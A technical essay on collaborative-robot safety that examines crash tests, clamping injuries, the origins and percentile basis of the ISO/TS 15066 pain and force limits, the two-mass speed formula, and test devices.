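Three KUKA industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, then struck a simplified copy of the dummy's head. At the same speed, the HIC hardly differed between the two heaviest robots. Once a robot is much heavier than a head, extra mass makes little difference, because the head bounces away at a speed that depends on the robot's speed. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by a huge robot at 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) to running head first into a wall at the same speed.

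At speeds up to 2 m/s, the chance of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15 per cent. Impacts with the largest robot produced an HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, which Haddadin and colleagues convert to chances of 1.2 and 3.6 per cent. Both HIC values are still in the green range of the car scale.

Speed explains most of this. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s. If the contact behaves like a spring, the head's acceleration rises in proportion to speed while the duration stays the same, so the HIC rises with speed to the power 2.5. Going from 10 m/s down to 2 m/s therefore divides the HIC by about 56. The figures for the largest robot fit this rule well. Its HIC was 135 at 2.9 m/s, which scales to 248 at 3.7 m/s, and the measured value was 246.

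The green band also carries over a judgement about acceptable risk. A 3.6 per cent chance of serious head injury may be a good result for a car crash, because crashes are rare, but it would be far too high for a robot that might bump into its operator every week.

In free impacts with heavy robots, the chest turned out to be more vulnerable than the head, and the HIC does not measure chest injury. In the crash report, the 2,350 kg robot hit the dummy's chest at up to 4.1 m/s. The trunk was too heavy to move away quickly, so the robot kept compressing the chest for more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 milliseconds for a blow to the head. At top speed, the compression was potentially lethal even though the dummy was free to move. At 2 m/s, the injury level had already risen from "very low" to "low".

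### Broken bones with a low HIC

The HIC depends only on how the head accelerates. If a robot slowly squeezes a head against a wall, the head barely accelerates and the HIC stays close to zero, however hard the robot pushes. The worker in the 1981 accident died because a robot arm pressed into their back. Haddadin and colleagues also cite a report by the United Auto Workers, an American union, in which most robot injuries involved clamping.

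They therefore simulated each robot striking a clamped head at 2 m/s and then braking as hard as it could. They used contact force to predict fractures of the upper jaw, which breaks at 660 N in their analysis, and of the much stronger forehead.

| Robot | Weight | Force on upper jaw | Jaw breaks? | Force on forehead | Forehead breaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR light arm | 14 kg | 1.2 kN | Yes | 3.5 kN | No |
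| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 2.2 kN | Yes | 6.9 kN | Yes |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 5.1 kN | Yes | 16.3 kN | Yes |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 23.6 kN | Yes | 86.3 kN | Yes |

The force on the jaw depends heavily on the robot's mass. The heaviest robot exerts about 20 times as much force as the lightest. At 1 m/s, the light arm did not break the jaw, but the 0.6 kN it exerted was only about 10 per cent below the fracture force.

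Even the light arm is dangerous when nearly straight, because its joints gain leverage as it extends, much as a person can push hardest with nearly straight legs. In theory, the force grows without limit as the arm nears full stretch. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a rigid arm could break a clamped jaw if contact began more than 27 cm before that point. Collision detection reduced this danger zone to about 2 cm, because a slow squeeze gives the controller time to react. When they later clamped a real dummy this way, the forces on the head and chest stayed within tolerance, partly because the chest gave way and partly because the arm shut itself down when its joints overloaded.

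In the simulations, a heavy robot could also fracture the facial bones without clamping the face, at speeds of only 0.5 to 1.0 m/s. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, since the researchers assumed the stiffest contact they found in the literature. For the forehead, the same assumptions predict a fracture at an impact energy of 10 joules, while tests with cadaver heads usually produced none below 50 joules.

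By 2007, DLR's *Safe Robots* had concluded that the HIC was not an appropriate measure of injury in robotics because no robot exceeded its critical thresholds. Later tests with the full dummy qualified this slightly, because the 235 kg robot rose just above the lowest injury band at 4.2 m/s, but the conclusion holds at the speeds people would want for working with robots. Car engineers designed the HIC to separate life-threatening head injuries from lesser ones, and most of the injuries a robot might cause are lesser ones. A low HIC is good evidence that a free blow to the head won't kill someone, but it can't rule out a broken jaw.

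### Cuts, bruises and the drop tests

The 2007 crash tests left out sharp edges. Park, Haddadin and colleagues point out in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* that the head-acceleration and impact-force measures that robotics researchers used also didn't account for bruises and cuts. A screwdriver can pierce the skin without moving the head much, so measuring head acceleration gives almost no information about the wound.

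In *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (2010), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger tested robot-held sharp tools on biological tissue. In *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), Haddadin, Haddadin and a larger group of colleagues, including doctors, dropped weights with differently shaped tips onto pig tissue and examined the damage in medical terms.

A drop test lets researchers vary mass, speed and shape separately. They change the mass by adding weights and the speed by changing the height. A fall of 5 cm ends at about 1 m/s, and a fall of 20 cm at about 2 m/s. They can then examine the tissue directly instead of inferring the injury from a dummy's acceleration. For each shape, the results show how fast a given mass can strike before it causes a particular injury.

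The 2012 paper puts this relationship into the robot's controller. The controller calculates the effective mass at each point that might hit someone, meaning how heavy the arm would feel to the person it struck. Effective mass depends on the arm's weight, pose and direction of movement. The controller then looks up the highest acceptable speed for that mass and contact shape, and slows the robot if the planned movement is faster.

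Suppose tests with a wedge first caused an unacceptable injury at 1 m/s for a 4 kg mass and at 0.6 m/s for a 10 kg mass. A robot carrying a wedge-shaped tool would have to stay below 1 m/s in a pose where its effective mass was 4 kg, and below 0.6 m/s in one where it was 10 kg. With a rounder tool, it could move faster in both poses. The limit would change continually as the robot worked, but each value would be based on an observed injury.

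The method still depends on somebody deciding which injury is unacceptable, and on the controller knowing the shape of whatever the robot is holding. Drop tests on dead pig tissue also can't measure pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2022) make a related objection in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, that pig tissue cannot reproduce a person's conscious reaction to a collision. The drop tests are therefore much better evidence for a limit meant to prevent cuts than for one meant to prevent pain.

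### Were the 2006 limits too strict?

Haddadin and colleagues called ISO's limits "unnecessarily restrictive and overly undifferentiated" and argued that they reduced a robot's performance too much. The limits did not depend on the robot's mass, whether the person could move away, or the shape of the tool. But the researchers thought some tools needed stricter limits.

Their objection about mass is convincing. In the pose used for the crash tests, the 2,350 kg robot had an effective mass of about 1,870 kg, so at 0.25 m/s it had 58 joules of kinetic energy. The light arm had an effective mass of about 4 kg and had 8 joules at 2 m/s. By speed alone, ISO's rule would allow the heavy robot and prohibit the light arm, though the heavy robot could transfer seven times as much energy to a person it trapped.

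They were less convincing in claiming that ISO was conservative by more than a factor of ten in both force and speed. For force, that is true of the forehead, where they modeled a load of 4.4 kN in a 2 m/s impact. But the jaw breaks at 660 N, only 4.4 times ISO's limit, and their pessimistic speeds for facial fractures are just two to four times ISO's 0.25 m/s. These margins are also measured against fractures. BGIA, which wanted to rule out far milder injuries, limited clamping force on the face to 65 N in the same year, less than half of ISO's 150 N. Whether 150 N is too strict therefore depends on the body part and the injury the limit is meant to prevent, and ISO's rule specified neither.

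The case for ISO's approach comes mainly from its critics. Haddadin and colleagues explain that the standard was meant to keep robots slow enough for people to avoid them, and to allow only very low force or power where that was impossible. They also acknowledge that very little had been published on injuries caused by robots. With so little evidence, a simple cautious rule has the same practical advantages as a uniform teaching speed, and a manufacturer can apply it without knowing which part of the body the robot might hit. A more detailed rule based on the HIC would have looked more scientific but could have permitted collisions that break people's jaws.

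ISO dropped the 80 W and 150 N figures when it revised the standard in 2011. *産業用ロボットの安全規格について（主に安全性能）* (2015), a set of slides from Japan's occupational safety institute, explains that a separate specification, then a draft, would limit the force on the person's body and the speed of impact instead of the robot's output. That draft became ISO/TS 15066, which sets limits for each body region. In 2013, Japan kept its exemption for robots with motors of 80 W or less and began to allow other robots to work alongside people if they met the ISO standard or a risk assessment showed no danger to workers.

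## The table of pain limits in ISO/TS 15066

A table in an annex to ISO/TS 15066 contains the limits that replaced 80 W and 150 N. It lists the greatest force and the greatest pressure that a robot may exert on each part of a person's body. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes these limits as "indicating the onset of pain", which is true of the pressures but not of the forces. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the table to two German sources, the BGIA recommendations of 2009 and a study at the University of Mainz. Nearly all the force limits come from the BGIA recommendations, which were meant to prevent injury, while the pressure limits come from the Mainz study, which measured pain.

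### Fifteen regions and a survey of the literature

BGIA's limits for the face, 65 N of clamping force and 20 N/cm² of pressure, were among the strictest in its table of 15 body regions. For the forehead, it allowed 130 N for clamping, 175 N for an impact and 30 N/cm² of pressure. The front of the neck had the lowest limits, 35 N and 10 N/cm², and was the only region where BGIA allowed no more force for an impact than for clamping.

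Besides citing its literature survey, BGIA says in its statement of purpose that it derived these numbers by analogy from existing limits for closing edges, the places where a door or similar moving part can trap somebody. Both accounts can be true, because a survey may include other standards, but a limit borrowed from a standard for doors is only as good as the evidence behind that standard. All 45 values are multiples of five, so somebody must have rounded them or chosen them by judgement.

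Little research existed on how much force the human body can take. The Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN) asked the Fraunhofer research institute IFF in Magdeburg to survey it. KAN is a German organization through which employers, workers and the state look after safety interests in standards. For *Biomechanische Belastungsgrenzen* (2014), Behrens, Lerez and colleagues collected 1,036 titles and read the 407 that looked most relevant. Only 100 linked a specific load to a specific effect on the body, and 57 of those were highly relevant to safety at work. Twenty of the 57 were standards or regulations that gave no scientific grounds for their limits, which left 37.

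### A button pressed at first pain

The German accident insurers were already paying for new measurements. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how the Mainz researchers held each person rigidly in place, sitting or standing, with aids such as vacuum mattresses. A machine pressed a square plunger, 14 by 14 mm with well-rounded edges, against one of 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 N every second until the person pushed a button to show that the pressure had become painful. The force and pressure at that moment were the person's pain threshold for that point.

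The subjects were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports 12,047 measurements and 16 bruises, about one bruise per 750 measurements. The total presumably includes repeats and failed attempts, since three rounds at 29 points on 100 people would make only 8,700 measurements, and DGUV elsewhere counts about 9,000 as fit for analysis.

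Pain thresholds varied greatly between subjects. The table shows two of the 29 points, the chewing muscle and the pad of the index finger on the less-used hand, and the limits that BGIA and ISO set for them. A tenth of the subjects had thresholds at or below the 10th percentile, and another tenth had thresholds above the 90th.

| Point and quantity | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | BGIA limit, 2011 | ISO limit, 2016 |
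|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle, force | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N | 65 N | 65 N |
| Chewing muscle, peak pressure | 34 N/cm² | 66 N/cm² | 182 N/cm² | 20 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² |
| Finger pad, force | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N | 135 N | 140 N |
| Finger pad, peak pressure | 84 N/cm² | 185 N/cm² | 341 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² | 270 N/cm² |

The 90th percentile for pressure at the chewing muscle is more than five times the 10th. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

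The pressures in this table are peaks recorded by a film on the plunger, and they are much higher than the average pressure under it. A force of 15 N spread evenly over 1.96 cm² would give less than 8 N/cm², but the median peak at the chewing muscle was 66 N/cm². In *Pressure pain thresholds*, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues report sharp pressure peaks over bone, while over muscle the pressure was highest around the corners of the plunger. They think these peaks may contribute to the pain. They also advise caution with the results for the forehead, breastbone, abdomen and spine, where the same person's peak pressures varied more between measurements.

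### What ISO kept and what it raised

*Collaborative robot systems* (DGUV, 2017) reproduces the limits and notes that ISO adopted them in ISO/TS 15066. The next table lists them beside BGIA's. Where ISO gives limits for several points in a region, the pressure column shows the range.

| Body region | Clamping force, 2011 | Clamping force, 2016 | Impact force, 2011 | Impact force, 2016 | Pressure, 2011 | Clamping pressure, 2016 |
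|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 175 N | none | 30 N/cm² | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 90 N | none | 20 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² |
| Neck, sides and back | 145 N | 150 N | 190 N | 300 N | 50 N/cm² | 140–210 N/cm² |
| Neck, front | 35 N | none | 35 N | none | 10 N/cm² | none |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 210 N | 250 N | 420 N | 70 N/cm² | 160–210 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 140 N | 210 N | 280 N | 45 N/cm² | 120–170 N/cm² |
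| Abdomen | 110 N | 110 N | 160 N | 220 N | 35 N/cm² | 140 N/cm² |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 180 N | 250 N | 360 N | 75 N/cm² | 210 N/cm² |
| Buttocks | 210 N | none | 250 N | none | 80 N/cm² | none |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 150 N | 190 N | 300 N | 50 N/cm² | 190–220 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 160 N | 220 N | 320 N | 50 N/cm² | 180–190 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 135 N | 140 N | 180 N | 280 N | 60 N/cm² | 190–300 N/cm² |
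| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220 N | 250 N | 440 N | 80 N/cm² | 220–250 N/cm² |
| Lower leg | 140 N | 130 N | 170 N | 260 N | 45 N/cm² | 210–220 N/cm² |
| Foot | 125 N | none | 160 N | none | 45 N/cm² | none |

ISO dropped the front of the neck, the buttocks and the feet, which the Mainz researchers had not tested. The clamping force limits stayed the same in nine of the other twelve regions. The limits for the neck and hand went up by 5 N, and the limit for the lower leg went down by 10 N. The two increases look like rounding to the nearest ten, though the limit for the face stayed at 65 N. DGUV doesn't explain any of the three changes.

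DGUV's publications give different sources for the force limits. *Pain threshold map* credits the Mainz study with both the force and pressure limits. In the notes to the 2017 table, DGUV attributes the forces to a literature study of 180 sources. The notes must be right, because BGIA had printed nearly all of these forces years before the Mainz study ended in 2014, and they are far above the forces at which the Mainz subjects felt pain. The reference number that the notes give for the literature study is that of a German workplace safety ordinance. DGUV presumably meant the next entry in the list, which is BGIA's recommendations.

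The level of injury that the limits are said to allow changed, although the forces hardly did. BGIA accepted injuries up to category 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, whereas DGUV describes the forces as thresholds for injuries below category 1. A limit of 65 N carries the same risk under either description, so either BGIA overstated the injuries its limits allow or DGUV understates them.

While the specification was still a draft, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded researchers at Buxton to study the evidence for its force limits. *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (RR906, 2012) examines how safe and reliable the limits were, how employers could test them, and whether the draft's whole approach was likely to protect people adequately. According to HSE's summary, the study also covered how people behave near robots, how often equipment fails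 and whether protective equipment is adequate against collision injuries. Four years later, ISO still took most of its clamping forces from BGIA.

Every pressure limit rose, by a factor of 2.3 at the shoulder joint and 5.5 on the face. People normally feel pain before they are injured, so changing the endpoint from injury to pain should have lowered the limits. Either BGIA's pressure limits were much stricter than its aim required, or the old and new pressures are not quite the same quantity. BGIA's limits, like the new ones, were for the local pressure within the contact area, but BGIA let employers estimate this from the force and the area.

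That estimate is unsafe with the new limits. Suppose a robot clamps somebody's cheek with 65 N through a flat part the size of the Mainz plunger. Dividing the force by the area gives 33 N/cm², well under the limit of 110 N/cm². But nine out of ten Mainz subjects felt pain at 26 N or less from a plunger that size. The pressure limit would prevent this contact only if the employer measured the peak pressure. DGUV therefore asks for measurements of both force and pressure. It reports that pressure is usually the deciding factor when a robot clamps a hand or forearm, because tools and workpieces have edges.

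The choice of plunger also restricts where the pressure limits apply. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, they are valid only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body.

### Twice as much for an impact

ISO allows twice as much force and pressure for an impact as for clamping, on the reasoning that tissue can tolerate more force when the load is brief. Zanella and colleagues put the dividing line between the two at half a second. For the factor of two, DGUV cites a 1997 paper on pain tolerance by Yamada and colleagues and a 2003 paper by Mewes and Mauser on limiting forces at crushing points. DGUV considers the factor conservative because the literature supports multipliers of at least two, and usually more. Yamada's earlier experiments may also be behind the old 150 N limit, but that connection is not on record.

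BGIA had been much more cautious, setting its impact force limits at no more than 1.5 times its clamping force limits, and at only 1.14 times for the thigh. ISO/TS 15066 set them at twice the clamping limits, which raised the permitted impact force by a third on the chest and by three-quarters on the thigh, although the clamping limits for those two areas had not changed. BGIA also used the same pressure limit for clamping and impact. On the pad of the dominant index finger, the permitted pressure in an impact rose tenfold, from 60 to 600 N/cm².

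Part of this may be because Yamada and colleagues studied pain, while the forces in the table are meant to prevent injury. A quick blow may hurt much less than a slow squeeze of the same force but be almost as likely to leave a bruise. Sound evidence shows that people tolerate brief loads better, but the same factor does not necessarily apply to both pain and injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* calls the multipliers "estimated factors" and describes later experiments to check them.

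ISO allows no increase for the skull, forehead or face, although BGIA had accepted impacts of up to 175 N on the skull and forehead and 90 N on the face. *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*, a summary on the trade site machinebuilding.net, explains that designers must prevent contact with these areas, and with the eyes, ears and larynx, whenever reasonably practicable.

It can be hard to tell which contacts qualify for the doubled limit. Suppose a robot pins a worker's hand against a table, detects the contact and backs away after 0.2 seconds. This is clamping under ISO's definitions, as Certifico reproduces them, because the hand cannot recoil, so the limit is 140 N. But Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, point out that a later passage of the standard also distinguishes the two kinds of contact by how long they last, and a reader who goes by duration would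 allow 280 N.

Kirschner and colleagues found five ways to assess a short contact with a trapped body part, and tried some of them on four commercial robots. They concluded that people might apply the specification incorrectly. DGUV's compromise for clamping is to compare the lasting force with the clamping limit and allow a brief initial peak up to the impact limit. Engineers can use this test, but it allows the higher force on a hand that cannot recoil.

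### Three-quarters of the subjects already felt pain

According to DGUV, each clamping pressure in the table is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds that the Mainz researchers measured. At that pressure, about 75 per cent of people would feel pain.

If the 100 subjects are ranked from most to least sensitive, the limit is the pain threshold of the 75th person. The first 75 pressed the button at that pressure or a lower one, and only the other 25 would feel pressure without pain. ISO would have had to use the 25th percentile to spare three-quarters of the subjects from pain.

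The published Mainz figures support this reading. ISO's limit for the chewing muscle, 110 N/cm², lies between the median of 66 and the 90th percentile of 182. Its limit for the finger pad, 270 N/cm², lies between the median of 185 and the 90th percentile of 341. In both cases, more than half the subjects reported pain at pressures below the limit.

This is hard to reconcile with how people describe the specification. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes it as forbidding unintended contact that causes stress beyond the onset of pain or even slight injuries. DGUV likewise describes the pressures as thresholds of pain occurrence. These descriptions are accurate if "the onset of pain" means a value taken from a group of volunteers, but they are wrong for most of those volunteers if it means the point at which each person begins to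 feel pain.

A limit at the 10th percentile would have spared about nine out of ten subjects pain. It would have been 34 N/cm² for the chewing muscle and 84 N/cm² for the finger pad, less than a third of ISO's values. BGIA's old limits were even lower, at 20 and 60 N/cm². If BGIA's local pressures are comparable with the Mainz peak pressures, replacing a literature survey with an experiment made the table considerably less protective against pain.

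DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) does not explain why ISO chose the 75th percentile, and mentions only that specific pressures "were selected from the data distribution". It does suggest a possible defence, since it treats low-level contact between people and machines as unpleasant but not an injury. If contact is rare and accidental, a committee could reasonably decide that a moment of slight pain is tolerable. A limit that spared the most sensitive tenth of workers might also make many robots too weak or slow to be useful. This would be a legitimate judgement about acceptable risk, but anyone who uses the table should know that ISO made it.

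The percentile also depends on who took part. Manual workers made up 40 per cent of the Mainz group and had higher thresholds than the other participants. In a workplace with fewer of them, more than three-quarters of the staff might feel pain at the limit. DGUV warns that the results can't readily be applied to people who are ill.

### Pain as a substitute for injury

The reasons for measuring pain are largely practical. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) explains that nobody had accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, and that experiments to collect it would raise ethical problems. The paper also assumes that pain begins at a lower load than injury, so a limit that prevents pain should prevent injury too.

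When Fraunhofer IFF planned its own pain tests on volunteers, its medical advisers refused to allow any on the neck muscle. Behrens and Pliske explain that nerves controlling vital functions run close to this muscle, and pressure on them could make a subject lose consciousness and fall. The Mainz researchers had tested the same muscle, and ISO's clamping limit for it is 140 N/cm².

The Mainz results support the assumption that pain comes before injury, since the subjects rarely bruised. But each subject stopped the machine at their own pain threshold. Someone at the 10th percentile for the chewing muscle stopped it at 34 N/cm², and the researchers did not then press that person's face with 110 N/cm². The low number of bruises therefore shows that people are fairly safe at their own threshold, but not that a sensitive person is safe at the 75th-percentile threshold. The latter would follow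 if everyone bruised at about the same pressure, or if people who feel pain at lower pressures don't also bruise at lower pressures, but the experiment could not test either.

This weakens the main argument for basing the limit on pain. If ISO had set the limit near the bottom of the range of pain thresholds, pain would have served as an early warning for nearly everyone. At the 75th percentile, most people already feel pain when the limit is reached, and how far they are from injury is unknown.

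KAN objected to pain as a criterion before ISO published the table. In recommendations printed with the study by Behrens and colleagues, KAN wrote that standards must not use pain to define categories of injury and should instead state the permissible force, with appropriate safety margins wherever reliable research is lacking. Yet KAN also proposed a new category of harmless contact, H, that would end at the pain threshold. The next category, S0, would cover superficial injuries that heal without treatment and do not break the skin.

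KANBrief's *KAN study* (2014) resolves the apparent contradiction. Researchers may use pain to find a limit, but the standard itself should limit the physical load that causes the pain. ISO's table meets this criterion because an engineer can check its limits with a force gauge and pressure film, without relying on anyone's report of pain. However, the table does not provide the margins that KAN wanted. The pressure limit was at or above the pain threshold of about three-quarters of the Mainz subjects, which left them no margin.

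*Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reports, however, that the Fraunhofer team thought a limit set at the onset of pain would restrict force and pressure too much, and was hitting volunteers to find more meaningful limits. The insurers at DGUV say that the acceptable severity may be either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the risk assessment.

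According to Behrens and Pliske, most of the limits were provisional because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published the specification. Park and colleagues later tested 90 Korean men and found 75th percentiles below ISO's limits at 14 of 15 points. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO moved its limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2 in 2025.

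## From a permitted force to a permitted robot speed

ISO's table limits force and pressure, but an engineer programs a speed. The robot usually can't correct the force once contact has begun. In ISO's collision model, a blow from a typical arm reaches peak force in about 4 milliseconds on the hand and 33 milliseconds on the chest. ISO/TS 15066 therefore contains a formula that converts each force limit into the highest speed at which the robot may hit someone.

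BGIA had no such formula in 2009. In its worked example, a hand could withstand 180 N and compressed by 1 mm for every 75 N, so the robot had 2.4 mm to detect the contact, stop and reverse. At 0.25 m/s, a robot covers that distance in just under 10 milliseconds.

### Two masses and a spring

ISO's model treats the body region as a spring of stiffness *k*. The chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm, so a force of 280 N pushes it in by 11.2 mm. The robot is a single mass, *m<sub>R</sub>*, moving at speed *v*, and the body region is a second mass, *m<sub>H</sub>*, at rest but free to move away.

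An arm fixed to a base doesn't hit with its whole weight. ISO estimates its effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, *M*, plus the load it carries, *m<sub>L</sub>*:

$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

On contact, the spring compresses, slowing the robot and pushing the body part away. The force peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is *m<sub>R</sub>v*/(*m<sub>R</sub>* + *m<sub>H</sub>*). Zanella and colleagues set out the rest of the derivation. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the difference is in the spring:

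$$\frac{1}{2}m_R v^2-\frac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)\left(\frac{m_R v}{m_R+m_H}\right)^2=\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The combined mass μ, which physicists call the reduced mass, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force *F* stores energy *F*²/2*k*. Setting this equal to ½μ*v*² at the permitted force gives the permitted speed:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

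Suppose an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carries a 5 kg load, so its effective mass is 15 kg. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and an impact limit of 280 N. The combined mass is 15 × 40/55 = 10.9 kg, and the permitted speed is 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s. The robot arrives with about 2.2 joules of kinetic energy. At peak force, the spring holds 1.6 joules, and the other 0.6 is the kinetic energy of the robot and chest moving together at 0.15 m/s.

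*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants, which match these once the chest's clamping limit of 140 N is doubled for an impact. All twelve of ISO's stiffness values are identical to BGIA's from 2009, so ISO probably took them, along with most of the forces, from BGIA. BGIA had assumed that tissue behaves like a simple spring, which it considered an adequate first approximation.

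The body masses can include more than the body part itself. Zanella and colleagues explain that a forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull a leg away from a blow.

### What changes the permitted speed

The table applies the formula to the same arm with three loads. The last column assumes that the body part is trapped and can't recoil, so μ equals the robot's whole effective mass and the lower clamping limit applies.

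| Body region | No load | 5 kg load | 10 kg load | 5 kg load, body part trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.36 m/s | 1.35 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Abdomen | 0.78 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Chest | 0.63 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 0.48 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Lower leg | 0.36 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.27 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Face | 0.14 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

The load affects the permitted speed for the chest and leg but hardly changes it for the hand, which is so light that any robot pushes it aside. The permitted speed also has a lower limit, because even an infinitely heavy robot could hit a chest at 0.28 m/s without exceeding 280 N, provided the person was free to move back.

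Trapping the hand cuts the permitted speed by a factor of ten. An engineer can easily miss this by using the clamping limit of 140 N in the formula but leaving the hand's mass at 0.6 kg. The result is 0.67 m/s, five times the permitted speed for a hand lying on a table. Kirschner and colleagues say that the specification gives no formula for clamping, so the engineer has to test it. Zanella and colleagues interpret the specification as using the same formula with the lower force limit, and warn that this may underestimate the risk.

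Published speeds for the hand show how much this choice matters. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates 0.26 m/s for a Universal Robots arm and 0.32 m/s for a KUKA arm at the impact limit, and half those speeds for clamping. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same impact speeds for the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa. Even without clamping, the formula gives speeds this low only if the hand can't recoil.

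If a robot can't detect which body part it might hit, its speed limit has to be safe for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that limit as 0.15 m/s for a Franka arm without a load, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible. The same arm could move more than ten times as fast if sensors could rule out both contact with the face and clamping.

### What the model leaves out

The model ignores that real tissue stiffens as it compresses, that real collisions are rarely head-on, and that a robot's motors may keep pushing after contact. An error in stiffness affects the permitted speed less than a proportionate error in force, because speed depends on the square root of *k*. If the true stiffness were double ISO's figure, the permitted speed should fall by 29 per cent, whereas halving the force limit would halve the speed.

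The shape of the contact affects the permitted speed only through the pressure limit. At the most sensitive point on the chest, ISO allows 240 N/cm² in an impact. A flat part with an area of 0.5 cm² could therefore exert at most 120 N, and the permitted speed in the example would fall from 0.54 to 0.23 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. In this example, that holds only up to about 1.2 cm², above which the force limit determines the speed.

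The estimate of the robot's mass is the most disputed part. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", partly because halving the moving mass often overestimates the effective mass. Zanella and colleagues compared ISO's estimate with effective masses calculated from the Franka arm's pose and direction of movement. With ISO's estimate, the permitted speed was only 56 to 90 per cent of the average permitted with the calculated masses, depending on the body region.

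ISO's rule can also underestimate a robot's effective mass. For the heaviest robot in DLR's crash tests, it gives 1,175 kg, while the effective mass is about 1,870 kg. If that robot trapped someone, the rule would permit a speed at least a quarter too high. Engineers may also lack the figures they need to apply the rule. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one of the four commercial robots they tested.

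The 2023 paper also objects that ISO assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues are more convincing on this point, because the force peaks before any bounce, so a bounce can't change the peak.

### Testing a real machine

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that ISO 10218-2 made keeping contact within limits mandatory in 2025, although the table of values remains informative. ISO/TS 15066 did not describe how to measure the forces. The Robotic Industries Association's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018) provided that description for the United States. It warns that a robot is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of the application.

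Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012) described an early prototype of the measuring device in *Collaborative Robotics*. A spring stands in for the body region, a pad softens the contact as skin and flesh would, and a pressure-sensitive film records the peak pressure. The tester secures the device where the robot might hit someone and runs the robot into it. The robot passes if both the brief initial peak force and the sustained force stay within their limits. BGIA wanted each pressure sensor to cover no more than 10 mm², since a larger one would average out the peak under a sharp edge.

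*Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (IFA, formerly BGIA, 2022) lists five springs for the measuring device, from 10 to 150 N/mm, and a 7 mm thick pad that acts as another spring of about 130 N/mm. Together, the hardest spring and the pad have a stiffness of 70 N/mm, less than half of what ISO assumes for the forehead. In the two-mass model, a fixed device would therefore register about a third less force than the same robot would exert on a forehead that couldn't move.

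IFA corrects for this by calculating the force at which the device has absorbed as much energy as the tissue could safely absorb. For tissue with the chest's stiffness of 25 N/mm and a limit of 280 N, a device with the 25 N/mm spring and the pad should read no more than about 257 N. Assigning 24 body locations to five springs still leaves errors of up to 25 per cent, and IFA recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one. IFA also says that many workplaces exceed the limits simply because the robot's safety parameters are set incorrectly.

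A fixed device also can't recoil, so it represents a trapped body part. The formula allows the 15 kg robot to hit a free hand at 1.35 m/s, but at that speed it would hit a fixed 75 N/mm spring with about 1,400 N, five times the impact limit. The test therefore can't confirm the table's speeds for a free hand, and an engineer who relies on the test will end up with much lower speeds.

### Limits on a robot that learns

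A learned controller may choose a movement that nobody has tested. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) therefore put a separate program, called a shield, between the controller and the motors. The controller proposed a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield calculated everywhere any part of the person could reach before the robot could stop. If the robot's path might cross that area, the shield carried out a braking movement it had already checked.

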